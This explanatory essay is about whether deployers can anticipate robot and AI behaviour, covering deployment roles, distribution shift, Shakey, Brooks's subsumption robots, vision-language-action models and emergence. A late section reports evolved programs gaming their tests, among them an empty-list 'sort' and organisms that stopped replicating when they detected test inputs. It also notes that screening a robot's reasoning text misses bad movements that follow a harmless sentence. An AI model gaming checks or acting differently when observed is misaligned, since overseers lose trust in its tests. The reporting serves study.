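# Can Deployers Anticipate What Robots and AI Systems Will Do?

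## What does it mean to anticipate what a machine will do?

The predictability of a robot or AI system is the degree to which people can tell what it will do in a setting before it runs there. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, frame this as the question "what will an AI system do?" They count good results as well as bad ones, so a system that works well in a way nobody foresaw was still unpredictable. They focus on deployment, when somebody has to decide whether to switch the system on.

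Most machines are easy to anticipate because they follow a sequence that an engineer wrote, in surroundings that barely change, as a lift or a washing machine does. Many modern robots and AI models are harder because training produces much of their behaviour and they operate in homes, on streets and on the internet. People also disagree about what machine intelligence is. Some see it as computation over an internal picture of the world, and others as behaviour that arises when simple parts interact with their surroundings. The two views lead to different expectations about how much anyone can foresee.

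A small example can introduce the vocabulary. A company builds a floor-cleaning robot and trains it in an empty laboratory. An office buys it and runs it in the evenings, while people are still at their desks. Amodei, Olah and colleagues used a fictional cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) to show how machine-learning systems can cause accidents, and cleaning robots have been a stock example since.

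### Who knows what

The designer, or developer, is whoever builds or trains the robot. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to use in a particular place, here the office. The operator, such as a night porter with a tablet, supervises the robot while it runs and can step in. One firm may fill all three roles. The European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, calls whoever develops a system and puts it on the market a "provider" and whoever uses it a "deployer". It uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so a porter who only supervises the robot is not an operator in the legal sense.

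The designer has the code, the training data and the test records. The deployer knows the site, including the glass wall by the kitchen, the cables under the corner desk and the drinks on Thursdays. The operator has the camera feed and knows what is happening now. One person seldom has all of this information. The Act's definition of "intended purpose" covers the context and conditions of use that the provider sets out in the instructions, so the deployer learns some of what the designer knows. The definition provides no way for the designer to learn what the deployer knows about the site.

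The designer's knowledge is also incomplete. A policy is the rule, written or learned, by which a system turns what it observes into actions. A designer can read a written policy line by line. For a learned policy, as Schiaffonati (2022) explains in *Explorative Experiments*, the designer chooses a family of models, such as neural networks, and supplies data, and an algorithm then sets the model's numerical parameters. If the result disappoints, the designer mostly tries another family and looks again. A designer may therefore have every line of code and still be unable to work out what the robot will do at a glass wall. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) finds unpredictability both in systems that keep learning after release and in static ones, whose policy is frozen before sale. A cleaning robot with a fixed policy, for example, can still meet an input that nobody has tried.

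### From the laboratory to the office

Unlike the empty laboratory, an office with people in it is an open environment, a setting whose possible situations no one can list in advance. Moving the robot there also causes distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Learning methods assume that both sets of situations come from the same distribution, meaning roughly that the same sorts of scene appear in the same proportions. Performance drops when new scenes break that assumption, and *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (2022), a survey of the problem, warns that the drop can be dangerous in a robot.

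The shift need not look large to a person. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated agent that learns to cross an empty grid from a start cell to a goal cell, then faces a test grid where obstacles in four cells cut across the best route. Because the agent has trained on a single layout, the paper treats freeing even one cell as a major shift. One cell is a fair part of a toy grid, but Schiaffonati describes much the same difficulty with physical robots. Even their designers struggle to foresee performance in settings only slightly different from the ones they tested, partly because they tend to collect training data in controlled places. She gives the example of a robot that must travel from A to B among obstacles its designers did not model. Round obstacles, such as most office waste bins, are common, yet they make the robot's behaviour almost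 impossible to predict, because errors can enter when it perceives the obstacle, when its software picks a way round, or when its wheels carry out the plan.

Designers can respond by stating an operational design domain, the conditions (places, speeds, weather) in which they mean a system to work. For the cleaning robot, this might be one storey with hard, dry floors and the lights on. Stating these conditions doesn't ensure that the office meets them, so somebody has to notice when it doesn't. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, January 2026) describes a related idea, the "valid operating range", which is the set of cases for which people can reliably predict that a system will be correct and safe. A designer can simply declare an operational design domain, but needs evidence to establish a valid operating range. If the declared domain is wider than the valid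 operating range, the designer means the system to work in some conditions where nobody can reliably predict that it will be correct and safe.

### Four things one may predict

Someone who asks what the robot will do tonight may want any of four kinds of prediction. An action prediction is about the robot's next act, such as turning left at the bin. An outcome prediction is about a result, such as a clean floor by seven in the morning. A rate prediction is about how often something will happen, such as the robot bumping a chair on about one evening in ten. A bound prediction is about what the robot will never do, such as exceed walking pace or enter the server room.

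A deployer can have one of these without the others. If a robot turns through a random angle whenever it touches something, no one can tell which way it will turn next, but the deployer can count on it to pass over nearly all of a closed floor given enough hours. Zhou and colleagues argue similarly that nobody can predict every time a self-driving car will steer or brake on a journey, but passengers only need to know whether they will arrive safely. If a robot instead runs an identical zigzag every evening, anyone can predict its moves, but its effects also depend on what people leave on the carpet, such as a stack of contracts.

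An outcome may be easier to predict than the actions that lead to it if it involves less irreducible randomness. Zhou and colleagues separate aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that no further information removes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited information or modelling power and which people can in principle reduce. A full list of a car's actions depends on the movements of every other car and pedestrian, so it contains a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. Safe arrival arguably contains less. This argument rests on examples, not measurements, and it depends partly on the forecaster's freedom to choose which outcome to forecast. "The floor will be clean" is much easier to predict than "nobody in the office will be annoyed", and a deployer may care more about the second.

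Knowing a system's average success rate is also not enough to predict whether it will succeed on a particular occasion. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars that all score 62.5 percent on average. One fails more often on winding roads, another fails more often in fog, and the failures of two more depend on both conditions. A simple formula using those two variables would not predict the failures of the last two. A passenger about to travel in fog would therefore need to know how fog affects that particular car, as well as its average score.

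Their other example is a program that sends each complaint to one of five departments. If it picks at random, nobody can expect to guess its next choice more than one time in five, but anyone can predict that it will route 20 percent of complaints correctly in the long run. Zhou and colleagues also give 0.20 as the predictability of this random router, which looks like a mistake. By their own definition, a forecaster who always bets on "wrong" would be right for about 80 percent of the complaints. A system can also be predictable without working well, since a router that always picks a wrong department is perfectly predictable but useless.

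Bounds need a different kind of support, because no number of nights without a spill can establish one. A robot that spills its tank on one night in a hundred still has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 nights dry, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. The way a machine is built supports a bound more securely. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that hardware and software limit the range of actions open to any machine, however unpredictable it is within that range. Amodei and colleagues list, among other hazards, a cleaning robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop. A robot with no arm will never do this, whatever its policy. But a bound on a machine's movements is weaker than a bound on harm, since even a very slow robot can trip a person who is walking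 backwards with a tray.

All four predictions also depend on who is predicting. Zhou and colleagues build this into their definition, which concerns forecasts of whether a system will do its job (its "validity"). They take a family F of possible predictors with a limited budget b, and define the unpredictability Q of a system in its setting as the smallest expected error that any of them can reach:

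Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S(p̂, v) ]

Here p̂ is the forecast, v is what happens, and S is a score that increases with the distance between them. Better predictors or a bigger budget may lower Q, but only to a floor. If an event happens at random 70 times in 100, the best possible forecast is 70 percent, and further study can't lower the expected squared error below 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

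The predictor may be a person, the system itself through its confidence estimates, or a separate model trained on the system's record. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of the same paper, distinguishes forecasts made before a system runs from checks on an output that exists but has not yet taken effect. Checking is easier, but it is only possible if the output can be held back. A chatbot's answer can be checked before anyone sees it, but once a robot arm has swung, it is too late to check the movement.

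People are imperfect judges of how well they can predict a machine. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. When the researchers made the program more random, the participants' predictions got worse, but they did not feel less able to predict it. A deployer who says after a week that a robot has become quite predictable is reporting a feeling, and someone would still have to test whether the deployer can predict what the robot will do.

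### Predicting, explaining, controlling

Discussions of AI often conflate predictability, understandability and control. Holland Michel (2020), writing about military systems in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, treats the first two as separate requirements: a system should do what people expect, and do it for reasons they can follow. Zhou and colleagues define control as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time. In the office, any one of the three can be present without the other two.

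One morning the deployer finds a broken vase and learns from the logs that low sun off the glass wall had dazzled the distance sensor. This explains the accident well, but nobody had predicted it, and the explanation came too late to prevent it. Zhou and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a delivery robot loses a parcel, and argue that the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure.

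The receptionist has noticed that the robot gets stuck beside the printer on humid evenings. She does not know why and cannot stop it, but she predicts it correctly nearly every time. A passenger who uses the weather to predict how well a self-driving car will drive is in the same position.

On the robot's first evening, the night porter knows nothing about how it usually behaves or how it works, but he has a red button to stop it. Schiaffonati recommends a large one for search-and-rescue robots, in case a machine endangers the people it is supposed to find. How useful such a button is without foresight is disputed. Zhou and colleagues hold that effective control requires prediction, because a driver who must take over in difficult conditions needs to know about them early enough. The porter's case suggests that the need for prediction depends on how quickly the harm happens. He can stop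 a slow robot on its way to the server room without having expected it to go there, but to prevent harm that takes half a second, he would have to anticipate it.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Known unknowns are questions that a deployer can list before the robot arrives but cannot answer, such as whether somebody will leave a bag in the aisle or whether the robot's software will mistake the black rug for a stairwell. Unknown unknowns are the questions nobody thought to list. Schiaffonati places the most severe uncertainty about robots in this second group, since no one can assign a probability to an event that no one has conceived.

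Machine-learning researchers use the same words in a narrower sense that is easier to measure. Bansal and Weld, in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, call an input a known unknown when a classifier's low confidence signals that its answer may well be wrong, and an unknown unknown when the classifier is highly confident and mistaken. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, trace such errors mainly to a mismatch between the training data and the cases that turn up in use, and conclude that the correction has to come from outside the model. Suppose the robot's vision software labels a clean glass door "open corridor" with 99 percent confidence. The two usages differ here, because the error is an unknown unknown in the classifier's terms, but the office manager, who walked into the glass in her first week, could have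 warned the designer about the door.

Deployers can sometimes guard against a failure without knowing what will cause it. i2Insights' *Blackboxing unknown unknowns through vulnerability analysis* (2019), which uses water storage as its example, recommends naming the vulnerability, leaving its causes in a "black box", and watching for signs that it is occurring. A moisture sensor under the robot's tank works this way, since it detects a spill whether the cause is a cracked seal, a kick or something no one has imagined.

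*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes a "known unknowns" paradox. All autonomous systems fail at some point, so people who use one can expect harm in general but have no idea when or how it will happen. This complicates the legal test of foreseeability, under which harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have expected that kind of harm. The paper adds that a machine's predictability varies with its surroundings and with how well the people involved can understand it.

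"Can deployers anticipate what their machines will do?" is thus too loose to have one answer. The precise question is which of the four predictions (action, outcome, rate or bound) a given designer, deployer or operator can make with the information they have, and for which settings. Examples of settings are the empty laboratory, the office within its stated conditions, and the same office when somebody brings in a dog one evening.

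## Is a robot's intelligence information processing or emergent behaviour?

An office manager may want to know which way the cleaning robot will go round the corner desk tonight. If the robot works out its route beforehand and stores it, the designer can print the route for her. If it only reacts to each chair or person it meets, no route exists until the robot has driven it, and she will learn more by watching. Roboticists have argued since the 1980s about which of these robots is the better model of intelligence. The planning robot fits the information-processing account, which treats intelligence as computation over an internal picture of the world. The reacting robot fits the rival emergent-behaviour account, which does without a central plan.

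### Symbols and Shakey

Newell and Simon gave the best-known statement of the information-processing account in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns, such as those in a computer's memory), combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression "designates" an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can "interpret" an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. For example, a robot's stored line "door 3 is open" designates the door if the robot's route depends on that line, and the robot interprets "go through door 3" by going through the door.

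Their hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people can organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon present both as claims that evidence could overturn, and compare them to the germ theory of disease.

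The hypothesis doesn't imply that anyone can predict what a given program will do. But Newell and Simon hold that a researcher can open a program, relate its structure to its behaviour, and find a flaw by reading it and studying a few runs, without building a hundred copies. They add that people can accurately foresee all the variations in the environment only when a task is limited in scope.

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built a robot along these lines, called Shakey, between 1966 and 1972. It was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and whisker-like touch sensors, and a mainframe computer steered it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical reports, which describe a cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting.

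In the sensing step, vision programs find boxes, doorways and the corners of rooms. The modelling step turns the results into statements in formal logic, such as which room a box is in or whether a door is clear. For the main experiments, the store of statements began with 170 entries, including estimates of the possible error in the robot's position.

A program called STRIPS does the planning. Each action available to it has a precondition, a list D of statements that the action makes false, and a list A of statements that it makes true. If S is the set of statements before the action, the program predicts that the set afterwards will be

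S′ = (S − D) ∪ A

To go through a door, for example, Shakey must be next to it and the door must be clear. The action deletes the statement that the robot is in the old room and adds the statement that it is in the new one. STRIPS searches for a chain of actions that makes the goal statement true. Together, the statements and the listed effects form a world model, which the robot uses to predict what follows from an action.

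A supervising program, PLANEX, then carries out the plan. After each action it checks which parts of the plan the current statements support. It may repeat a step, skip one, or run the same plan with different doors. If no part of the plan still fits, it returns to STRIPS for a new one.

Nilsson describes a test, which the team later filmed, in which someone types an order to block a certain door with box 2. STRIPS produces a five-step plan: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box into place. While Shakey is in the middle room, the experimenters put an unexpected box in front of the second door. The camera detects it, the software adds "box 3" to its statements, and PLANEX finds another version of the same plan that goes through a different room. On the new route, Shakey drives through the doorway it has to block before blocking it.

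Anyone who had read the original plan would have predicted the outcome correctly, but not the actions from the second door onwards. The plan would have left out some actions even if nobody had interfered. A lower-level routine works out how to push box 2 around another box in the way, so the plan doesn't include the path of the push. The plan also omits the stops Shakey makes to photograph a door frame or some other landmark when its estimated position error grows too large.

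A deployer of a robot like Shakey would therefore inspect the plan and the statements behind it, but the statements can be wrong. Shakey's store marked every room but one as "known", meaning that no new objects would appear there, and the software used this to decide when to take pictures. The robot might well have failed to photograph an unexpected box in a "known" room until a whisker touched it. The designers kept such surprises rare by simplifying the rooms. In *Shakey*, a retrospective by some of the people involved, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall large painted blocks and dark baseboards that helped the camera, aids that an office in the evening lacks. They guess that the robot travelled less than a kilometre in total.

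### Brooks and Allen

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the cycle itself was the problem. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a conventional robot as a chain that passes information from sensing through modelling and planning to the motors, and the robot can't run until every link exists. Brooks proposed dividing the work by behaviour instead. Engineers first build a complete robot that does one simple thing, such as avoiding objects, and debug it thoroughly. They then add a layer for a more demanding behaviour without changing the old one. Every layer connects sensors to motors and runs all the time. A higher layer takes control by blocking a signal in a lower one or replacing it with its own, and Brooks named the design the "subsumption architecture" after this takeover.

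Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and three layers. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes the layers most plainly.

The bottom layer avoids objects. It treats every sonar echo as a push away from whatever returned it, weakening with the square of the distance. If the sum of the pushes is large enough, the robot moves in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stops the robot when something is directly in front of it. With this layer alone, Allen sits in an open space until someone approaches and then moves away. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

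The middle layer wanders. Every ten seconds or so it picks a random heading, which the software adds to the pushes from obstacles.

The top layer looks for a distant place and steers the robot towards it. Its heading replaces the random one, and the software adds it to the same pushes. Because the pushes keep the robot from following that heading exactly, the top layer tracks the robot's actual path from the turning of its wheels and sends corrected headings.

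The sum that steers the robot is roughly

f = h + Σ (k / dᵢ²) uᵢ

where h is the wanted heading, dᵢ is the distance to obstacle i, uᵢ is the direction from that obstacle to the robot, and k sets how strongly obstacles push. To take made-up numbers, let h have length 1 and let an obstacle one metre away also push with strength 1. A person standing two metres off, ahead and 45 degrees to the right, pushes with strength 1/4 and bends the robot's course about 12 degrees to the left. At one metre the same person would bend it by about 68 degrees. Once the robot has gone by, the push fades and the top layer's corrected heading brings the robot back towards its goal.

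An onlooker sees a robot walk a neat curve around a person, but none of the robot's layers contains that curve. The top layer holds a goal and an estimate of the distance covered, and the bottom layer holds only the pushes acting at that moment. The path is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole system that is not stated in the description of its parts and is hard to derive from it. How hard it must be to derive is disputed. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars from the same laboratory, are a smaller example. One layer drove the car towards moving objects and another stopped it before it hit anything, so the cars followed people at a distance although no layer was designed to keep them at a distance.

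The same sum can trap the robot. With the numbers above, a flat obstacle one metre directly ahead exactly cancels the wanted heading, so f is zero. The real Allen got stuck in a similar way when faulty sonar readings put a goal on the far side of a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly balanced, and the robot stood still. After a few seconds, another module detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new goal.

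A deployer can make some predictions about a robot like Allen by reading its layers. The reflex that stops the robot kept working unchanged when Brooks added layers, so tests of the reflex on the simple robot still gave some information about the complete one. The habit of fleeing from people carried over less neatly, because the higher layers replace the bottom layer's steering signal whenever they direct the robot somewhere. To predict the robot's path, the deployer has to run it in its setting, with the furniture in place and people walking about.

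Such runs are evidence only about the conditions in which they took place. Brooks reports that Allen hit nothing in several hours of operation, but notes that the moving obstacles had deliberately moved slowly. He concedes that a fast enough object or a cluttered enough room might cause a collision. Similarly, a few quiet evenings of operation in the office would give the deployer no evidence about what the robot will do when someone runs through it.

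### The ant and the vehicles

Brooks's first principle in 1986 was that complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment. He took it from Herbert Simon, who had also proposed the symbol system hypothesis. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon describes an ant crossing a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but most of the complexity comes from the beach. The ant has a general sense of the direction home and a few ways of dealing with pebbles and slopes.

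The ant's rules may be short enough to learn, but predicting its path also requires a survey of every pebble on the beach. Predicting a robot's path through an office requires the same detail about its surroundings, and is harder because the people there move around.

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg considers how simple machines appear to an observer. He imagines a small cart with two light sensors at the front and two motor-driven wheels at the back. Each sensor is wired to the wheel on its own side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. When a lamp stands to the left, the left wheel turns faster and the cart swerves right, away from the lamp. A second cart has the wires crossed, so it turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. Onlookers readily call the first cart a coward and the second aggressive, though only the wiring differs.

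Braitenberg concluded that inventing such machines is easier than analysing them. A cart's builder can see at once what it does, while an observer has to guess at the mechanism and tends to guess one that is too complicated. A deployer who did not build the robot is in the observer's position. Many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour for a week in an office, but they may produce different behaviour once the furniture is moved. Even a designer who knows all the wiring needs to know the robot's surroundings, such as where the lamps are, to predict what it will do.

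### The argument over concepts

In 1986 Brooks still called map-making crucially important for a mobile robot, but by 1990 he was arguing that the symbol system hypothesis was fundamentally flawed. He held that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot need only sense it appropriately and often enough. His objection to symbols was partly practical. A planner needs its perception system to deliver named objects and their relations, but the right description depends on the task. A robot trying to reach a bunch of bananas needs to know about boxes and what is above what, which is quite different from what it needs to decide whether the bananas are rotten. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, he advocated doing without explicit representations and specially prepared environments altogether, as Jordanous (2020) recounts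 in a historical perspective on the paper.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in the same year with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991). He grants that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, if the creature's perception is well tuned to its task. But he denies that all intelligent activity can work this way, because some tasks need concepts. Concepts let a creature treat things that look different as the same kind of thing, and think about things it can't currently perceive. His examples include predicting what other agents will do and taking precautions against a danger that is still out of sight, which a creature can't do just by sensing the world as it is now.

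The objection matters to a deployer who wants to give a robot rules. A robot steered only by sonar echoes cannot follow the rule "Never enter the server room", so the deployer would have to turn it into something the robot can sense, such as a closed door. A robot that stores a map with named rooms can use the rule almost as written, but the rule will fail whenever the map is wrong.

Brooks bases his answer largely on evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, mammals 250 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He infers that moving and sensing in a changing world is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reason are fairly simple once a creature can do that. He considers the rival explanation that evolution sped up because symbols had emerged, but rejects it, arguing that robots built around symbols had performed worse than his. The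 comparison is loose because the robots did different jobs in different places. Language models have since learned to write and prove theorems without first learning to move. This fits his view that movement is hard, but counts against the idea that reasoning has to be built on it.

Brooks's plan for Allen listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects up to reasoning about how objects behave and changing plans accordingly. By 1986 he had finished the lowest two and started on the third. He had not yet built the higher levels that would have answered Kirsh's objection.

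In the retrospective on Shakey, Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of symbolic AI, offers an example for the other side. He recalls evaluating a large humanoid for a Japanese corporation in 1993. It could walk without falling and climb stairs, but it had no goals and could not solve problems. In *Intelligence with Representation*, Steels takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that robots may not need symbolic representations for much of their sensing and moving, but argues that representations become crucial for higher levels of cognition. He proposes that robots develop their own representations by playing language games with one another.

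### Hybrid architectures

Engineers mostly settled this question by using both approaches. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes how subsumption caused a burst of enthusiasm in the mid-1980s and then reached what he calls a "capability ceiling". Its most ambitious product, a robot named Herbert that collected soda cans, was unreliable. Later designs typically have three layers that differ in how they compute, whereas Allen's layers differed in what they did.

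The bottom layer is a set of reactive skills that link sensors to motors, much as Allen's layers did. The middle layer, a sequencer, switches skills on and off to carry out a routine job and has prepared responses for common failures. The top layer, a planner, reasons about goals, time and resources. Gat sorts the layers by the information they keep. The bottom one keeps little or none, the middle one keeps a record of the past, and the top one works with predictions of the future.

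Shakey, the most famous planning robot of its time, was already partly built from reactive rules. One of its routines for going through a door was a table of conditions and actions. The software scanned down the table to the first condition that was true, carried out the action beside it, and started again from the top. If Shakey was near an open door, it lined itself up, and if the door's status was unknown, it took a picture.

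In a hybrid cleaning robot, the planner might schedule the kitchen before the corridor, the sequencer might skip the kitchen if the door is shut, and the skills would steer around the bins. A deployer can find the order of the rooms in the plan and the response to a shut door in the sequencer, but needs trial runs to learn how the robot gets past the bins. Inspecting each layer separately can still miss problems in how they interact. If the planner allows ten minutes for the kitchen, but the skills spend forty minutes giving way to people on a busy evening, the corridor is left uncleaned even though every layer has worked as designed.

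### Robots that turn images and instructions into movement

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and produce movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from large numbers of images and texts to answer questions about pictures. They train it further on recordings of robots at work, often steered remotely by a person, so that it learns which movement followed which image and instruction.

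The network needs a way to express movements. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, divides each part of a movement, such as how far the hand shifts sideways or how wide the gripper opens, into 256 steps. The model can then output a movement as a short string of numbers, the same way it outputs words. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the process repeats. In π0, a 2024 model from the company Physical Intelligence, a separate part of the network instead starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a smooth stretch of movement lasting a second or more. Because the starting numbers are random, the same image and instruction can lead to different movements.

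Several later models produce text before they move a robot or vehicle. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, first writes the next small task, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movement. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, pairs two models. One breaks a request into steps and can look things up on the web, and the other writes reasoning in ordinary language and moves the robot. Nvidia applied a similar idea to driving in January 2026 with Alpamayo 1, which produces a written account of its reasoning along with a proposed path for the car.

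These machines clearly process information in a broad sense, and their internal states represent a good deal about cups and sinks. It is less clear that they are symbol systems of the kind Newell and Simon had in mind. Nobody wrote the representations, which are long lists of numbers in which an engineer can't just look up "the cup is on the table". The "necessary" half of the hypothesis implies that analysis would find a symbol system in these machines, and researchers disagree about whether analysis finds one.

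The simpler models seem to move more like Allen. They look at an image, move, and look again, without storing the hand's complete path in advance. Many of them use only the current images, so a robot that has just put a cup in a drawer and closed it has no record of where the cup went. This is the kind of difficulty Kirsh described. One way around it is to add a model that plans in words, which brings back the hybrid architecture, with one network replacing the old planner and another replacing the hand-written skills.

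The words again give the deployer something to inspect, but they are a weaker guide than Shakey's plan. When PLANEX reached the step "go to this door", it called a specific routine, and the programmers had written down what that routine required and what it would change. When a vision-language-action model writes "pick up the plate", the sentence becomes one more input to the network that produces the movement. Training makes the movement likely to match the sentence, but no rule guarantees it, so the gripper can still close on the bowl. STRIPS also used preconditions to check that a step was possible, which the planning model does not necessarily do.

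The words also tend to come too late to help a deployer predict what the robot will do, because the model writes them from what the camera shows at that moment. They are more useful to an operator, or to a program that screens each sentence and holds back the movement if the sentence mentions the server room. Screening will catch a bad intention that the model has put into words, but not a bad movement that follows a good sentence. To find out how often that happens, the deployer has to run the robot in the office and count.

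## Does "emergent" describe the machine or the limits of its observer?

A robot built from simple behaviours needs a rule for combining them. Brooks's robot Allen, for example, steered by adding pushes together. The roboticist Ronald Arkin calls such rules coordination functions. He pointed out in a 1998 textbook that they are algorithms with nothing mysterious in them, yet the finished robots often surprise their designers. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) take up his question, "Why can we not predict their behavior exactly?"

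When a supplier calls a robot's behaviour "emergent", the word may mean only that the designers have not analysed the parts well enough, in which case better theory would remove the surprise. Or it may describe the machine itself, if some machines behave in ways that nobody can work out in advance. The difference matters to a deployer because in the first case a better analysis may be worth paying for, and in the second only trials will help.

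### A test that relies on surprise

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, propose a three-part test for when to use the word "emergent". They modelled it on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which relies on a human judge and leaves intelligence undefined. First, a designer must have described simple local interactions between the system's parts in one language, L1. Second, an observer who fully knows the design must describe the whole system's behaviour in another language, L2. Third, the observer must be surprised because they cannot readily see how the interactions in L1 produce the behaviour in L2. Because people are easily surprised, the surprise must last after the observer has thought about it.

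One of Ronald and colleagues' cases is a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. On a white cell, the ant paints the cell black and turns right. On a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. After thousands of moves, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely in one direction. Ronald and colleagues know the rules and still find the highway surprising, so the ant passes their test for emergence.

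One robot follows walls by combining two behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls. Steels called its wall-following emergent because neither behaviour uses the category "same distance from the wall". Ronald and colleagues reply that it is not emergent, because anyone who knows the two behaviours can easily deduce that the robot will follow walls.

Their third case is a flock of simulated birds. Each bird steers away from crowding, matches its neighbours' heading and moves towards their average position. The flock parts around obstacles and joins up again. This was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues think one could now deny it that label because the technique has become common in computer graphics, even though the program is the same. They accept that the diagnosis is "contingent upon the sophistication of the observer".

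The test therefore measures a relation between a machine and a person, and it sets demanding conditions for the person. An office manager who has never seen the robot's design does not meet the second condition. The robot's behaviour may surprise her even if its designer could quickly deduce it, so her surprise is not evidence that the behaviour is emergent.

### Three grades of surprise

Ronald and Sipper use two imaginary office robots to show what the test means for engineers. The first is a mail cart that follows tracks painted on the floor. The client asks, in L2, for a cart that visits certain areas, doesn't get stuck and leaves people room to pass. The engineer specifies a track layout in L1. Geometry and experience with similar carts connect the layout to the behavior the client wants, and the engineer expects no surprises, which Ronald and Sipper call "unsurprise".

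The same client then orders a robot to pick up litter at night. The engineer produces it with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many control programs, scores them, and makes altered copies of the best ones over many generations. In tests the robot follows strange paths and clears 72 percent of the items on the floor. The engineer can't fully explain this performance in terms of sensors, motors and control rules. If the client changes the building or the disposal policy, the engineer can only evolve the robot again on site. This is "unsurprising surprise", in which the engineer expects the robot to work but doesn't understand why it does. "Surprising surprise", the third grade, is an outcome beyond anything the engineer had allowed for.

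The engineer can predict the mail cart's actions, but has only a rate for the litter robot, and that rate is reliable only for the floor where the tests took place. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper describe another imaginary case that shows the danger of relying on test results elsewhere. A neural network that recognises faces scores 98.5 percent in the laboratory but 2.3 percent on its first day at the entrance to city hall. The engineer discovers that the lighting is different, but cannot trace how it upsets the network's connections, and can only retrain the network there. Ronald and Sipper recommend a strict review of testing before any product with an emergent component goes on sale, because no theory establishes the limits within which the component works.

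They invented these cases, including the percentages. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 real ones, first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Karl Sims wanted creatures that could walk and scored them by average speed over ten simulated seconds, but he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A program-repair system called GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which counted as in order.

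Charles Ofria's case took longer to resolve. He wanted to study evolving programs whose rate of replication could not improve, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The rates rose anyway, because programs had evolved that stopped replicating when they received the test inputs. He made the test inputs match the normal ones, but then programs evolved that performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some still passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking replication along each line of descent and removing the faster programs as they ran.

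These results are easy to understand afterwards, but Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight bias makes readers underestimate how surprising they originally were. The anecdotes show that such surprises occur in many laboratories, but they don't show how often, because the editors picked the best from 90 submissions.

### Behaviour that only simulation can derive

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defines emergence without referring to surprise. He starts from a system's "microdynamic", the rule by which its parts change, and its external conditions, which are its starting state and any later inputs or chance events. A property of the whole system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the microdynamic and external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule again and again. Simulating further ahead takes proportionally more work, whereas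 a formula gives the position of a steadily turning wheel a thousand hours from now as easily as one hour from now.

His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that glide away. The only known way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits within 51 by 109 cells.

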